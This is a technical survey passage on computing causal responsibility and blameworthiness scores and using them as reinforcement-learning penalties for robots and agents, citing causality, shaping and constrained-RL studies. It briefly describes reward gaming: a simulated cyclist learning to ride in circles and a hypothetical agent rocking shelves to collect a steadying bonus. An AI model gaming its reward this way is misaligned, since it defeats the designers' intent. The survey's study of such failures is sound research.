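The choice of variables can change the degree of responsibility. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 in a coarse model that leaves out whose rock hit, and 1 in a finer model that records it. Her score returns to 1/2 if the modeller rules out the contingency in which Billy misses an intact bottle.

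The coarse model halves a thrower's score only when someone else also throws. Someone who throws alone scores 1 in all three versions, so the designer can't correct for the halving by doubling the penalty weight, because that would also double the penalty for throwing alone. A robot trained with the coarse model would be penalized half as much for toppling a shelf when another machine was also pushing it over.

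The choice of outcome matters just as much. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study crashes of a simulated self-driving car on a track with obstacles. They look for the smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash, so they have to decide what "the same crash" means. In one run, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but in a different way. If the outcome is "the car crashed", the removed obstacle looks irrelevant. If the outcome is the car's exact path, the slightest change to any obstacle changes the outcome, and the search finds no explanation. They suggest grouping crashes by the obstacle the car hit. A designer who wants to penalise damage might instead group crashes by how much damage they caused.

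They also treat the shape of the track as fixed background, so a badly designed bend can never count as a cause. They count an obstacle as a possible cause only if the car's sensor had detected it before the crash. The other obstacles stay in the simulation because removing a detected obstacle may lead the car to hit one it had not yet reached.

### Why a model that predicts well is not enough

Suppose a robot turns left (*A* = 1) or right (*A* = 0) beside a shelf, and the shelf falls (*F* = 1) or stands (*F* = 0). *U* is a coin toss, worth 0 or 1. Here are two possible models:

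- Model 1: *F* = *U*
- Model 2: *F* = 1 if *A* = *U*, and 0 otherwise

In both models the shelf falls half the time, whichever way the robot turns. Suppose the robot turned left and the shelf fell. Both models imply that *U* was 1. Under Model 1 the shelf would also have fallen after a right turn, so the left turn was not a cause. Under Model 2 the shelf would have stayed up, so the left turn was a cause and scores 1. No experiment with left and right turns can tell the models apart, because the robot makes only one of the two turns in any episode.

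The same problem affects the earlier example of Joe, whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of a cold from 20% to 30%. Chockler and Halpern assume that 20% of people would catch a cold either way, 10% only if Joe sprays, and 70% not at all. Under that assumption, the spraying causes one in three of the colds that occur when he sprays. They note in a footnote that other models would fit the story. In one such model, 30% of people catch a cold only if Joe sprays, 20% only if he does not, and 50% never do. The rates are still 20% and 30%, but the spraying now causes every cold that follows it. Joe's share of a cold that costs $300 could therefore be anything from $100 to $300, and statistics on spraying and colds cannot narrow the range.

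Counterfactual harm has this problem too. Treatment 2, which cured 80% of patients and killed the 20% who were allergic, had an expected harm of 0.1 because the model assumed that allergy and natural robustness were independent. With the same survival rates, the harm would be 0 if no allergic patient would have recovered untreated, and 0.2 if all of them would have.

A common fix is to assume a particular form for the noise. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses the Gumbel-Max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced. For each possible next state, the model adds a random number to the logarithm of that state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. One can then work out what would have happened after another action by keeping the random numbers and changing only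 the probabilities.

In the shelf example, the probabilities are the same for both turns, so the same state is selected and the shelf falls either way. The Gumbel-Max assumption therefore agrees with Model 1. When there are only two possible outcomes, it always gives the smallest share of but-for causation that the probabilities allow. Under this assumption, Treatment 2 has a harm of 0 if the model records only survival, because nobody who would have lived untreated dies under a treatment that raises the survival rate. The assumption would then erase the difference between the two treatments that counterfactual harm was meant to capture.

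Where possible, it is better to measure what the noise stands for. If doctors tested for the allergy beforehand, they could observe how many allergic patients recover without treatment and would not need to assume anything about the overlap. In the warehouse, a record of how workers had loaded the shelf might also remove the need for an assumption. A simulator is easier to work with because its code determines what would have happened under a different action, provided that each stored random number belongs to a particular event. If the simulator takes the next number from a list instead, a changed action can shift which numbers all later events receive, so the rerun no longer has the same context.

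Another option is to average over the models that fit. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* does this, and suggests that sceptical readers treat the spread of the scores as a sensitivity analysis. If the designer starts with equal confidence in Models 1 and 2, the left turn gets an average score of 1/2. More data will not change that average, because both models predict the data equally well.

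Blameworthiness avoids the problem because it compares the probability of the outcome under different actions, so it is 0 for the left turn and 0.1 for Joe's spraying in either model. This is a considerable advantage in training and partly makes up for its poor results in cases of overdetermination and preemption.

### Recovering the context

Even with the right equations, the record of an episode may not determine the context, because many values of the noise could have led to the same recorded events. Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw ten contexts consistent with the record, calculate each agent's degree of responsibility in each, and average the results.

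They tested this on card games in which two agents play as a team against two opponents, and compared the averages with the scores calculated from the true context. In more than three quarters of the runs, neither agent's score was off by more than 0.25. The best results came from a nine-card version of Goofspiel, where the error was at most 0.15 in 86% of runs. More computing would not have helped much, because the error remained even when the search had enough steps to find the exact scores for most of the sampled contexts. The experiment also assumed the Gumbel-Max model, so these figures leave out any error from choosing the wrong noise model.

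An error of 0.25 would be serious in a court case but matters less in training. If the noise model is right, the averaged penalty equals the true penalty over many episodes and varies less between episodes. A wrong noise model shifts the penalty in the same direction every time, and the agent will learn from that error.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Once the model and context are fixed, the but-for test takes only one rerun of the model for each alternative action. If the outcome changes, the degree of responsibility is 1 and no search is necessary. If the outcome stays the same, the program has to search for a contingency, which takes much more computation. With 20 other two-valued variables, there are about a million sets of variables to try, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

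Computer scientists classify such problems by how hard they are in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, even though finding one may take a very long search. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a method that solves them all quickly. The class Σ₂ is one level up, and even checking a proposed solution to a problem in it may take a long search.

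*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) compares two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Under the original 2001 version, deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete if every variable has two values, and Σ₂-complete if variables can have more. Under the 2005 version, it is Σ₂-complete in both cases.

The increase comes from a safeguard in the 2005 definition. Halpern and Pearl added it because their original definition counted the loader of the unfired gun as a cause of the prisoner's death. The outcome must now still occur under any subset of the contingency's changes, so a program must check every subset, which takes a long search even when all the variables have two values. If the supposed cause consists of several events, the program must also show that no smaller set of them qualifies as a cause. That makes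 the problem harder still, and Aleksandrowicz and colleagues defined a new complexity class, D₂, to describe it.

Halpern proposed his modified definition in 2015 partly because it is easier to compute. Since it only freezes variables at their actual values, it needs no safeguard, and a single run of the model can check a proposed contingency. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is therefore in NP again, however many values the variables have. A cause made up of several events still requires checking that no smaller subset of them is enough.

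Computing a degree of responsibility takes little more computation than reaching a yes-or-no verdict. Chockler and Halpern's method repeatedly tests whether the score is at least some value, and each test halves the range of possible values. A model with 1,000 variables needs about ten tests, though each test may be very hard. The degree of blame requires a separate calculation for each situation the agent considered possible, and a designer can run these in parallel.

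### Tree search

Triantafyllou and Radanovic speed up the search by organising it as a tree. Each path through the tree picks a time step, an agent and a different action for that agent, and then either stops or adds another change. The program reruns the episode with these changes to see whether the outcome differs.

The program saves time in two ways. When a set of changes reverses the outcome, it discards larger sets that contain that set, since they cannot be minimal. It also spends more time on branches where it has already found high degrees of responsibility or where the losing team came closer to winning. It focuses on each agent in turn so that none is neglected.

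The tests used Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with 50 lost games for each setting and ten runs per game. In ten-card Euchre, the program always found the exact scores within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion. In ten-card Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. In 13-card Goofspiel, the hardest setting, 96% of runs reached the target. For games that large, the researchers could compare the results only with lower bounds on the true scores.

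These comparisons somewhat overstate the method's advantage. An exhaustive search must finish before it can guarantee its answer, but the researchers timed the tree search only until it reached an answer they already knew. A designer who didn't know the answer would not know when to stop. A plain search through the same tree also reached the right scores long before it finished. Compared with that search, the saving was almost fivefold in one setting and at least 30% in several others.

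The search also considered at most four changed actions at a time. With such a limit, an agent whose many small faults add up to an accident scores 0 if preventing the accident would have required changing five or more actions. Raising the limit takes a lot of computation. If two robots take 20 actions each, with five alternatives to each action, there are already about 58 million ways to change up to four actions.

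Even the faster method is slow for training. A ten-card game for four players involves 40 card plays, so the 420,000 steps needed to score one game are equivalent to playing at least 10,000 games. A designer could reduce the computation by scoring only episodes that end badly, or by training a second model to predict the scores.

### Random sampling

Elimelech and colleagues estimate responsibility by removing random sets of obstacles from the track and rerunning the simulation. If the original crash no longer happens, the removed set is a candidate. They discard any candidate that contains a smaller one, and give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining candidate it belongs to.

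With too few samples, this method can give a positive score to an obstacle that had nothing to do with the crash. Suppose the program removes an important obstacle together with an irrelevant one, but never removes the important one alone. Both then score 1/2, when the correct scores are 1 and 0. A penalty calculated this way would sometimes punish a robot just for being nearby.

The researchers did not measure such errors. They used the scores to decide which obstacles to try first when looking for an explanation, and counted the simulator runs they needed. There were 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of runs needed to find a smallest explanation.

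| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided search, 100 samples | Guided search, 200 samples | Guided search, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search takes less effort than the exhaustive one in only half of the twelve settings, although Elimelech and colleagues conclude that it takes less. When there are few obstacles, the sampling takes more effort than it saves. With 12 or 15 obstacles and 200 samples, the guided search needs about a third as many runs as the exhaustive search.

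It finds a smallest explanation only because it finishes by trying every subset of its first answer. Without that last stage, it needed only 109 runs with 15 obstacles and 100 samples, but its median explanation had 9.5 obstacles instead of 3. This suggests the estimated scores were a rough guide at best. Exact scores might not have been much better, because they measure which obstacles were necessary for the crash, while the explanation must be a set that is sufficient for it.

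### Averaging over contingencies

The 2026 framework estimates probabilistic causal impact (PCI), which is how often the outcome depends on an event across randomly drawn contingencies. This is easier than determining whether any contingency makes the outcome depend on the event. In the simplest version, the program repeatedly picks a few possible causes to change and some other variables to freeze, then reruns the model with the same noise. An event's score is the share of draws including it that changed the outcome.

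The main speed test joins many copies of the Suzy and Billy story, with four variables per pair, and the final outcome requires every bottle to break. For each pair, the program must identify which of the two throwers was responsible. An exhaustive search hit the one-hour time limit at 17 variables, while PCI continued to between 73 and 145, depending on the settings. PCI was correct more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables (73 to 89 according to an appendix), compared with 50% for guessing. With equal numbers of samples, freezing variables raised average accuracy from 86% to 94%.

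The test suits the method because the pairs do not affect one another, and a contingency that reveals the cause still does so when the program freezes more variables. But if only one contingency among a very large number reveals the cause, sampling can take as long as trying them all. The test also checks only which thrower scores higher, but a penalty depends on the size of the score.

PCI is also a different score from the degree of responsibility, not an estimate of it. In one example, a desert traveller has two enemies. One poisons the traveller's water and the other shoots a hole in the canteen, so the traveller dies of thirst. In one variant, PCI gives the poisoner 1/8 and the shooter 1/2, even though the poison would not have worked anyway. The poisoner's 1/8 comes from draws in which the shooter does not act. Using this score as a penalty might usefully discourage poisoning, but it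 would penalize the poisoner for a death the poison did not cause.

The designer must also decide which variables the program may freeze. In another example, a bank rarely checks women's credit and usually turns them down without a check. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit. If the program may freeze the result of the credit check, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199. If it may not, her gender scores 0.210 and her credit 0.240, which reverses the order. The paper's default advice is to let the program freeze every variable that is neither a possible cause nor the outcome. This takes more samples but is less likely to hide a real cause.

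### Language models as judges

A designer could skip the equations and use a language model to judge from an accident's log who caused it. This would take far less compute than 420,000 simulated steps, and it would work where nobody can write a causal model. But the verdict would not follow from any stated definition, and it would still depend on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A language model may also reproduce human patterns of blame from its training text, such as the leniency that Carro and Lagnado found towards an AI system that follows orders.

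Designers can check for some of these faults with cases whose answers are known. For example, they could describe the chains of Suzys and Billys in words and see whether the verdicts change with the names or the order in which the events are described. A more cautious approach is to have the language model propose only the variables and equations, and have an ordinary program compute the score. People can then inspect and correct the causal model before training starts.

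## Turning a score into a reward

Suppose a robot can reach its next delivery by a quick route or a careful one. The quick route earns 20 points and knocks down a shelf with probability 0.8. The careful route, the safest available, earns 10 points and knocks one down with probability 0.3. With no penalty, the robot learns to take the quick route. To change that with a responsibility score, a designer has to decide what form the extra reward term takes, when to apply it, whether to base it on what happened or on what was likely to happen, and how much weight to give it.

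### Why strict shaping cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for a move from state *s* to state *s*′, never changes which policies are best. The proof takes a few lines. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest expected return the agent can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. Then

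*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

where the maximum is over the next action *a*′. Subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the brackets:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − Φ(*s*′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with *Q* − Φ in place of *Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper, adds that the identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. If episodes end and there is no discounting, the final state must have zero potential.

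Suppose the designer sets Φ to −100 once the robot has knocked over a shelf and to 0 before that. Without discounting, the robot loses 100 points when the shelf falls and gets them back when the episode ends, so the quick route is still its best option. No choice of Φ can make an agent give up a blameworthy act that increases its total reward under the original reward function.

Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial estimates of *Q* include the potential. A potential based on blame therefore works like an initial guess that experience later overrides.

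Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added term will change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to designers who already know certain things about how the environment behaves. A penalty for blame is therefore bound to change the best policy in some environment. Klassen cites a well-known case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Similarly, an agent that gets a bonus for steadying shelves, but no penalty for rocking them, could learn to rock and steady them repeatedly.

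Some methods called shaping are really penalties. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) adds a term to the reward that grows with the difference between the agent's policy and a policy estimated from human behaviour. The term is subtracted when the agent favours an action that people almost never take, and added when the agent neglects one that they nearly always take. In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, and there are babies on 16 of the squares. The original reward counts only steps and milk, so all 48,620 shortest routes score the same. With the extra term, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. The term is not potential-based. A potential-based term would be useless for this purpose because it would not change which policies are optimal.

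### When to charge

A score based on actual causation can be computed only after the outcome has happened, because an event that has not occurred has no causes. The simplest arrangement is to penalize the agent once, at the end of the episode, as Tue Herlau does in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*. In that paper, the final reward includes −100 for a forest fire, multiplied by the agent's largest degree of blame for any of the fire's causes.

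If an agent discounts future rewards, a penalty has less effect the longer it comes after the action that caused the harm. Suppose a robot loosens a shelf at step 40, the shelf falls at step 400, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A penalty of 100 at step 400 is worth only about 2.7 at step 40, so the robot has little incentive to avoid delayed accidents. A designer who trains on recorded episodes can avoid this by computing the score at the end of the episode and applying the penalty at step 40.

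If the penalty stays at the end of the run, the state has to include a record of the earlier act. Otherwise, two situations that look identical to the robot can lead to different penalties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), on agents that learn to follow norms, includes a function that keeps such a record. It returns −1 if the agent itself, rather than some outside cause, defeated a norm, and carries that value through the rest of the run.

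Penalising individual steps suits harms that don't show in the final result. *RLVP* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that phones people outside business hours, which doesn't affect whether it settles a billing dispute. The method rewards the outcome and penalises each harmful step. In five training runs of a small language model on command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold with no significant change in task success. But the model rarely solved the tasks with or without the penalty, so this test was very unlikely to reveal any loss of ability.

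### Realised or expected

The designer can penalise the robot only when a shelf falls, or penalise every push in proportion to the probability that the shelf will fall. As with Joe's insecticide, the average penalty is the same, but penalising actual falls is noisier, and much noisier when accidents are rare. If a push topples a shelf once in a thousand times, 77% of training batches of 256 episodes will contain no fall, even if the robot pushes the shelf in every episode. A penalty based on probability applies to every push, whether or not the shelf falls.

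*TAP* (2026) measured a similar problem in AI agents that can either act on a request at once or check first. Acting at once usually earns more reward, but in about one episode in ten it does damage. On three benchmarks, harmful episodes carried 10%, 2% and 4% of the weight in the training objective, and the average reward favoured acting at once. An expected charge would make the training signal less noisy but would not change the average, so when the average favours the risky act, the designer has to raise the weight on harmful episodes or use an objective other than the average.

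The expected penalty also depends on a model of the risk, and real accidents can reveal that model's mistakes. It therefore seems sensible to use expected penalties where the designer has a good simulator, and to keep a realised penalty for accidents the simulator did not predict.

### Penalty or constraint

With a penalty of λ points per fallen shelf, the robot always takes the quick route until λ exceeds 20, then always takes the careful one. A constraint can lead to a mix of the two routes. If the designer limits the chance of a fall to 0.4, the robot's best policy is to take the quick route one time in five.

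Penalties and constraints are closely related, because a common way to enforce a constraint is to turn it into a penalty and let the training algorithm find the weight. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trains the agent on *r* − λ*c*, where *c* is the cost, and keeps adjusting λ by checking sampled episodes against the original limit. According to *CSPO*, some penalties can also match a constraint exactly at a finite weight, but only if the penalty function has a sharp corner at the limit and the problem meets further conditions.

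*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. It accepts that fixed penalties fit into standard training software, often work well enough, and suit soft preferences and measures with no clear threshold. But it objects to using them for convenience when a requirement is non-negotiable, because they turn the requirement into a trade-off. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and a policy that meets the limit in training may break it afterwards, as may one trained with penalties.

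By that reasoning, the choice depends partly on the score. Blameworthiness is a difference in probability, so a limit such as "raise the chance of a fall by at most one percentage point per shift" has a clear meaning. A limit of 0.2 on the average degree of responsibility is much harder to interpret, because an agent could reach it by being solely responsible for one accident in five or by bearing a fifth of the responsibility for every accident. Degree of responsibility therefore works better as a penalty, unless the limit is zero.

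*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) uses a responsibility score to constrain each training update instead of the finished policy. The agents are self-driving cars merging onto a motorway. For each action a car could take, the program simulates eight futures for each affected car and averages only the two worst, so that rare dangers still count. A car's responsibility is how much more risk its actual action creates than a safer version of its current policy would. The program counts only increases in risk, separately for each affected car, so protecting one car can't offset endangering another.

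If a planned update would break the safety limits, the program looks for a nearby policy that respects them, and it requires the more responsible cars to cut risk by more. If the cars cannot all meet these requirements, the program scales them down and eventually drops them. In dense traffic, the cars merged successfully in 31% of test episodes, versus 18.67% for the best rival method, and their crash rate was 56% lower than the best rival's. These figures are for the whole system, which also rewards cars for helping one another.

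A weakness of the method is that it assigns an agent less responsibility for a risky act the more often the agent already chooses it, because the safer policy is a reweighted copy of the current one. Suppose we use the two routes' probabilities as the risks and the paper's setting for how strongly to favour safety. A robot that picks either route half the time then has a responsibility of 0.31 when it takes the quick one, while a robot that takes the quick route 99% of the time has a responsibility of 0.008. Measuring risk on a larger scale would reduce this effect, but comparing the act with the best available alternative is safer.

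### Choosing the weight

If the harm can be valued in points, the weight should equal that value. For example, if replacing a shelf means a loss of 30 points, the outcome penalty should be 30, and the robot will then sacrifice up to 30 points to prevent a fall that would otherwise be certain. If the harm can't be valued this way, the designer needs a weight large enough to enforce a requirement.

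The smallest sufficient weight is the agent's gain from the worse act divided by the difference in score, which is 10/0.5 = 20 for the two routes. In a realistic task the designer doesn't know these numbers for every situation, but *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a bound that needs less information. If total cost is allowed to exceed a threshold *c* with probability at most α, a sufficient weight is the return the agent would lose by never exceeding *c*, divided by α*c*.

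A similar argument works for responsibility scores. Suppose the best policy with a score of zero returns 10 and the best policy overall returns 20. Then the optimal policy under a penalty weight of λ has an average score of at most 10/λ, because otherwise the zero-score policy would beat it. A weight of 100 therefore guarantees an average score of at most 0.1. That is five times the weight needed for these two routes, which is typical of a guarantee that covers the worst case.

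The weight can also be too large. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) recommends the smallest sufficient penalty, because very large ones can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. A robot that loses 10,000 points the first time it touches a shelf may never learn to work near shelves. The sufficient weight also depends on the discount factor and how the environment behaves, so a weight that works in one warehouse may fail in another.

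The penalty weight set in the code may not reflect how strongly the penalty affects training. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested weights from 0 to 1 with an agent that had to avoid lava. When the penalty was added to the reward in the usual way, the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, cut visits to the lava almost to the minimum, and a second penalty, for battery use, made no difference. This is probably because this kind of algorithm compares each attempt with a group of others and divides by the spread of their rewards. If the attempts earn the same task reward, they differ only in their penalties, so even a tiny penalty determines how they compare. Rescaling each term before combining them gave more balanced results, and the agent reached its goal more often.

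### When blameworthiness adds nothing to an outcome penalty

Computing a responsibility score takes much more work than checking whether a shelf fell, so the designer needs to know when the score would change what the agent learns. The derivation below is this reference's own and gives conditions under which a blameworthiness score would not change what the agent learns.

If all acts cost the same and the probabilities are correct, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness reduces to

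blameworthiness of *a* = Pr(φ if *a*) − *p*

where *p* is the lowest probability that any available act would give. Since *p* is the same for every act, the two penalties differ by a constant and rank the acts in the same order. With λ = 30:

| | Quick route | Careful route | Advantage of careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome penalty | 20 − 30 × 0.8 = −4 | 10 − 30 × 0.3 = 1 | 5 |
| Blameworthiness penalty | 20 − 30 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 − 30 × 0 = 10 | 5 |

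Under either penalty, the careful route wins once λ exceeds 20.

Mu and Najib use the same difference to measure the total responsibility that members of a group share, which they call the attributable value. In their example, a car is certain to be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of being late if it turns right, so the attributable value of turning left is 0.8. For a single agent, the attributable value is also its degree of responsibility.

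The result extends to many steps. Let *m*(*s*) be the lowest probability of the outcome that the agent could still achieve from state *s*, with *m* = 1 once the outcome has happened and 0 once it no longer can. Score each act by how much it raises *m* on average, which is its blameworthiness if the agent does its best from then on. Over an episode the increases add up, the intermediate terms cancel, and the expected total is

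Pr(φ under the policy) − *m*(starting state)

The second term is the same for every policy, so without discounting, the summed blameworthiness penalty and the outcome penalty have the same best policies. The blameworthiness penalty is the outcome penalty plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of −λ*m*(*s*) that drops to zero at the end of the episode. The shaping can speed up learning because the robot is penalized when it creates the danger, not when the shelf falls.

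Limits are also easier to set on blameworthiness than on falls. For the two routes, a limit of 0.1 on blameworthiness has the same effect as a limit of 0.4 on falls. But the designer could also set a limit on falls that no policy can meet, such as 0.2. Some policy can always meet a limit on blameworthiness, even a limit of zero, and the same limit can apply in a safe warehouse and a dangerous one.

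All this depends on scoring each act against the best continuation. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) instead defines the blameworthiness of a single decision with the rest of the policy held fixed. Suppose a robot enters a narrow aisle and then drives fast, which has a 0.5 chance of causing a fall. Driving slowly or using a wide aisle would have carried no risk. Against the best continuation, entering scores 0 and speeding scores 0.5. With the policy held fixed, entering also scores 0.5 because the robot was going to speed, so the total of 1 counts the same risk twice. Holding the policy fixed may be reasonable when judging one decision, but the scores no longer add up to the policy's excess risk.

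### What breaks the equivalence

An agent can learn something different from a score than from an outcome penalty only if one of these conditions fails. The table shows the two routes' scores after each of four changes.

| Change | Quick route | Careful route | Weight needed for the careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | Above 20 |
| The score allows for the cost of the careful route (*N* = 20) | 0.25 | 0 | Above 40 |
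| The agent believes the quick route's risk is only 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | Above 100 |
| The quick route is the default action | 0 | 0 | No weight is enough |
| The fall is certain, and the score is the degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0 | Above 20 |

In the second row, the designer treats the 10 points the robot would lose by taking the careful route as an excuse for not taking it. This counts the loss twice, because the robot's reward already includes it. Excusing the robot because of the careful route's drawbacks makes more sense when they affect somebody else and are missing from the reward, for example if the route blocks a fire exit.

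The third row uses the robot's own beliefs, and the robot's ignorance makes the penalty five times weaker. An outcome penalty does not have this problem, because the rate at which the shelves fall does not depend on what the robot believes.

The fourth row compares each act with a fixed default and counts only increases in risk, so the robot gets no credit for reducing the risk from 0.8 to 0.3. (For counterfactual harm, the row also assumes that the careful route never knocks over a shelf that the quick route would have left standing.) If the designer also credits decreases, the score again differs from the outcome probability by a constant, so the equivalence holds again. Some designers may leave out that credit deliberately because they don't want a delivery robot to go looking for accidents to prevent.

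Discounting is another exception. A penalty at the moment of danger counts in full, while a penalty for a fall 360 steps later is discounted to almost nothing. The step-by-step score would therefore make the robot more careful here than an outcome penalty of the same weight.

### Clean hands

The last row of the table penalizes the robot for its degree of responsibility. Suppose another machine is certain to topple the shelf, and the robot would also knock into it on the quick route but not on the careful one. Because the shelf falls either way, an outcome penalty is the same on both routes, and the robot's blameworthiness is 0. But either machine's push would be enough to topple the shelf, so the robot's degree of responsibility on the quick route is 1/2. If λ is above 20, the robot takes the careful route, giving up 10 points to avoid being a cause of a fall that happens anyway.

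Herlau thinks an agent should make this kind of sacrifice. In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, a camper can choose a safe site or an easier, unsafe one, and a pyromaniac will burn down the forest either way. Herlau holds that choosing the unsafe site still deserves blame, because agents are to blame for exactly what they cause. He does not claim that this principle covers all of morality.

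Penalizing the robot for being a cause also has a practical advantage that does not depend on any view about blame. It helps protect against overconfidence about what the other machine will do. Suppose the designer's model gives a 95% chance that the other machine will topple the shelf, when the true figure is 50%. The robot's blameworthiness on the quick route should be 0.5, but the model makes it 0.05, so with λ = 30 the penalty is only 1.5 points and the robot takes that route. The expected degree of responsibility is 0.75 with the true figure and 0.525 with the wrong one. Even with the wrong one, the penalty is almost 16 points, and the robot stays away. Penalizing causes also helps when the other machine is learning under the same penalty, since both may stay away and leave the shelf standing.

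However, the 10 points may represent something people need, such as a delivery of medicine, and when the fall is certain, the robot gives them up without preventing any harm. Avoiding responsibility can also increase the harm. Suppose a robot can lower an unstable shelf and break one crate, or stand back while another machine pulls the shelf down and breaks five. If the outcome is "a crate breaks", lowering the shelf has a degree of responsibility of 1 and standing back has 0, because a crate breaks either way. A robot trained on that score would let five crates break. Scoring each crate separately solves this case, as scoring each death separately did for the trolley.

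The arguments on both sides support a small penalty for being a cause, plus a larger one for making the outcome more likely. Beckers's score does this by giving the chance of causing the outcome a weight α. If α is 0.1 and λ is 30, the robot loses 3 points for contributing to a fall that was certain anyway. It will stay out of the accident if doing so loses it fewer than 3 points, but not if it loses 10.

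## What agents did when trained or selected with such scores

In theory, a penalty for being a cause keeps an agent from contributing to an accident that would happen anyway. Herlau turned the camping story into a simulation to test whether an agent would learn this. Other researchers have used similar scores to guide exploration, to correct how a team of cars drives, and to choose a drug dose. The most similar experiments with language-model agents use simpler penalties.

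### Blame as a reward

In *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, the agent earns 10 points for camping at a safe site and 20 for camping at an unsafe one. A pyromaniac will burn down the forest anyway, so a 100-point penalty for that outcome applies whatever the agent does. The agent scores −90 for safe camping, −80 for unsafe camping and −100 for not camping, so its best policy is to camp at the unsafe site and burn down the forest.

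Herlau instead multiplies the 100 points by the agent's highest blame for any of the fire's actual causes under the 2005 definition. Despite its name, this blame is not Chockler and Halpern's expected degree of responsibility. It measures how much the agent hastened the cause:

blame = 1 − *T*(*s*, *a*) / *T*⁺(*s*)

*T*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of steps before the cause occurs if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *T*⁺(*s*) is the longest delay the agent could have achieved.

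Herlau uses time because probability gives the wrong answers here. The forest is certain to burn, so the agent's choice does not change the probability of a fire. When the agent burns the forest itself, the episode ends before the pyromaniac acts, which makes it look as if the agent controlled the pyromaniac. The program avoids this by treating any event that has not happened by the end of an episode as happening about ten steps after the end.

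*T*⁺ also depends on earlier acts. Suppose a robot could keep a shelf standing for another 100 steps, but it loosens a bolt, so the shelf will fall in 10. Its blame is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. One step later, 9 steps remain and no action can extend that. If *T*⁺ were just the best delay still available, it would also be 9, so the blame would be 0 and the robot would no longer be penalized for loosening the bolt. Herlau's program therefore sets *T*⁺ to the larger of the best delay still available and its own previous value minus one. Here that is 99, so the blame is 1 − 9/99 = 0.91. If the robot then tightens the bolt and the shelf can stand for 200 steps, *T*⁺ rises to 200 and the blame falls to 0. Herlau thinks a usually reckless driver who has an accident on a day of careful driving does not deserve blame for it, and this reset is meant for such cases.

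Herlau compared this penalty with the plain outcome penalty. Both kinds of agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for each action in each state. The pyromaniac had a 10% chance of acting at each step. The table shows average returns from testing 50 trained agents on 100 episodes each. These returns include the full 100-point penalty for a fire, whoever caused it.

| Setting | Return, blame-trained agent | Return, plain Q-learning | Blame for the unsafe campfire | Blame for the pyromaniac's act |
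|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pA* = 1 | −90.0 | −80.0 | 0.989 | 0.002 |
| *pA* = 0.7 | −90.6 | −82.3 | 0.741 | 0.016 |

The blame-trained agent camps safely, while the plain one burns the forest. The blame-trained agent's lower return is what Herlau intended, because training penalizes it almost only for its own fires. At *pA* = 1, it loses about 0.2 points for the pyromaniac's fire and 98.9 for its own, so safe camping scores 9.8 points and unsafe camping −78.9.

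The paper defines *pA* as the chance that the agent's action has no effect, but that does not fit the table, because at *pA* = 1 neither agent could set up camp and both would get a return of −100. The figures make sense if *pA* is the chance that the action works.

The experiment is a weaker test of actual causation than it appears. When the agent burns the forest, the episode ends before the pyromaniac does anything. The causal model then contains only one fire-starter, and the but-for test is enough to identify the campfire as a cause. The Halpern-Pearl definition is needed only when both fires occur, which does not happen in these runs. When both do occur, the definitions disagree about whether the camper is a cause. Herlau also wrote the causal model by hand and specified which states correspond to which variables, so the agent learned which causes it could influence but did not have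 to learn what causes forest fires.

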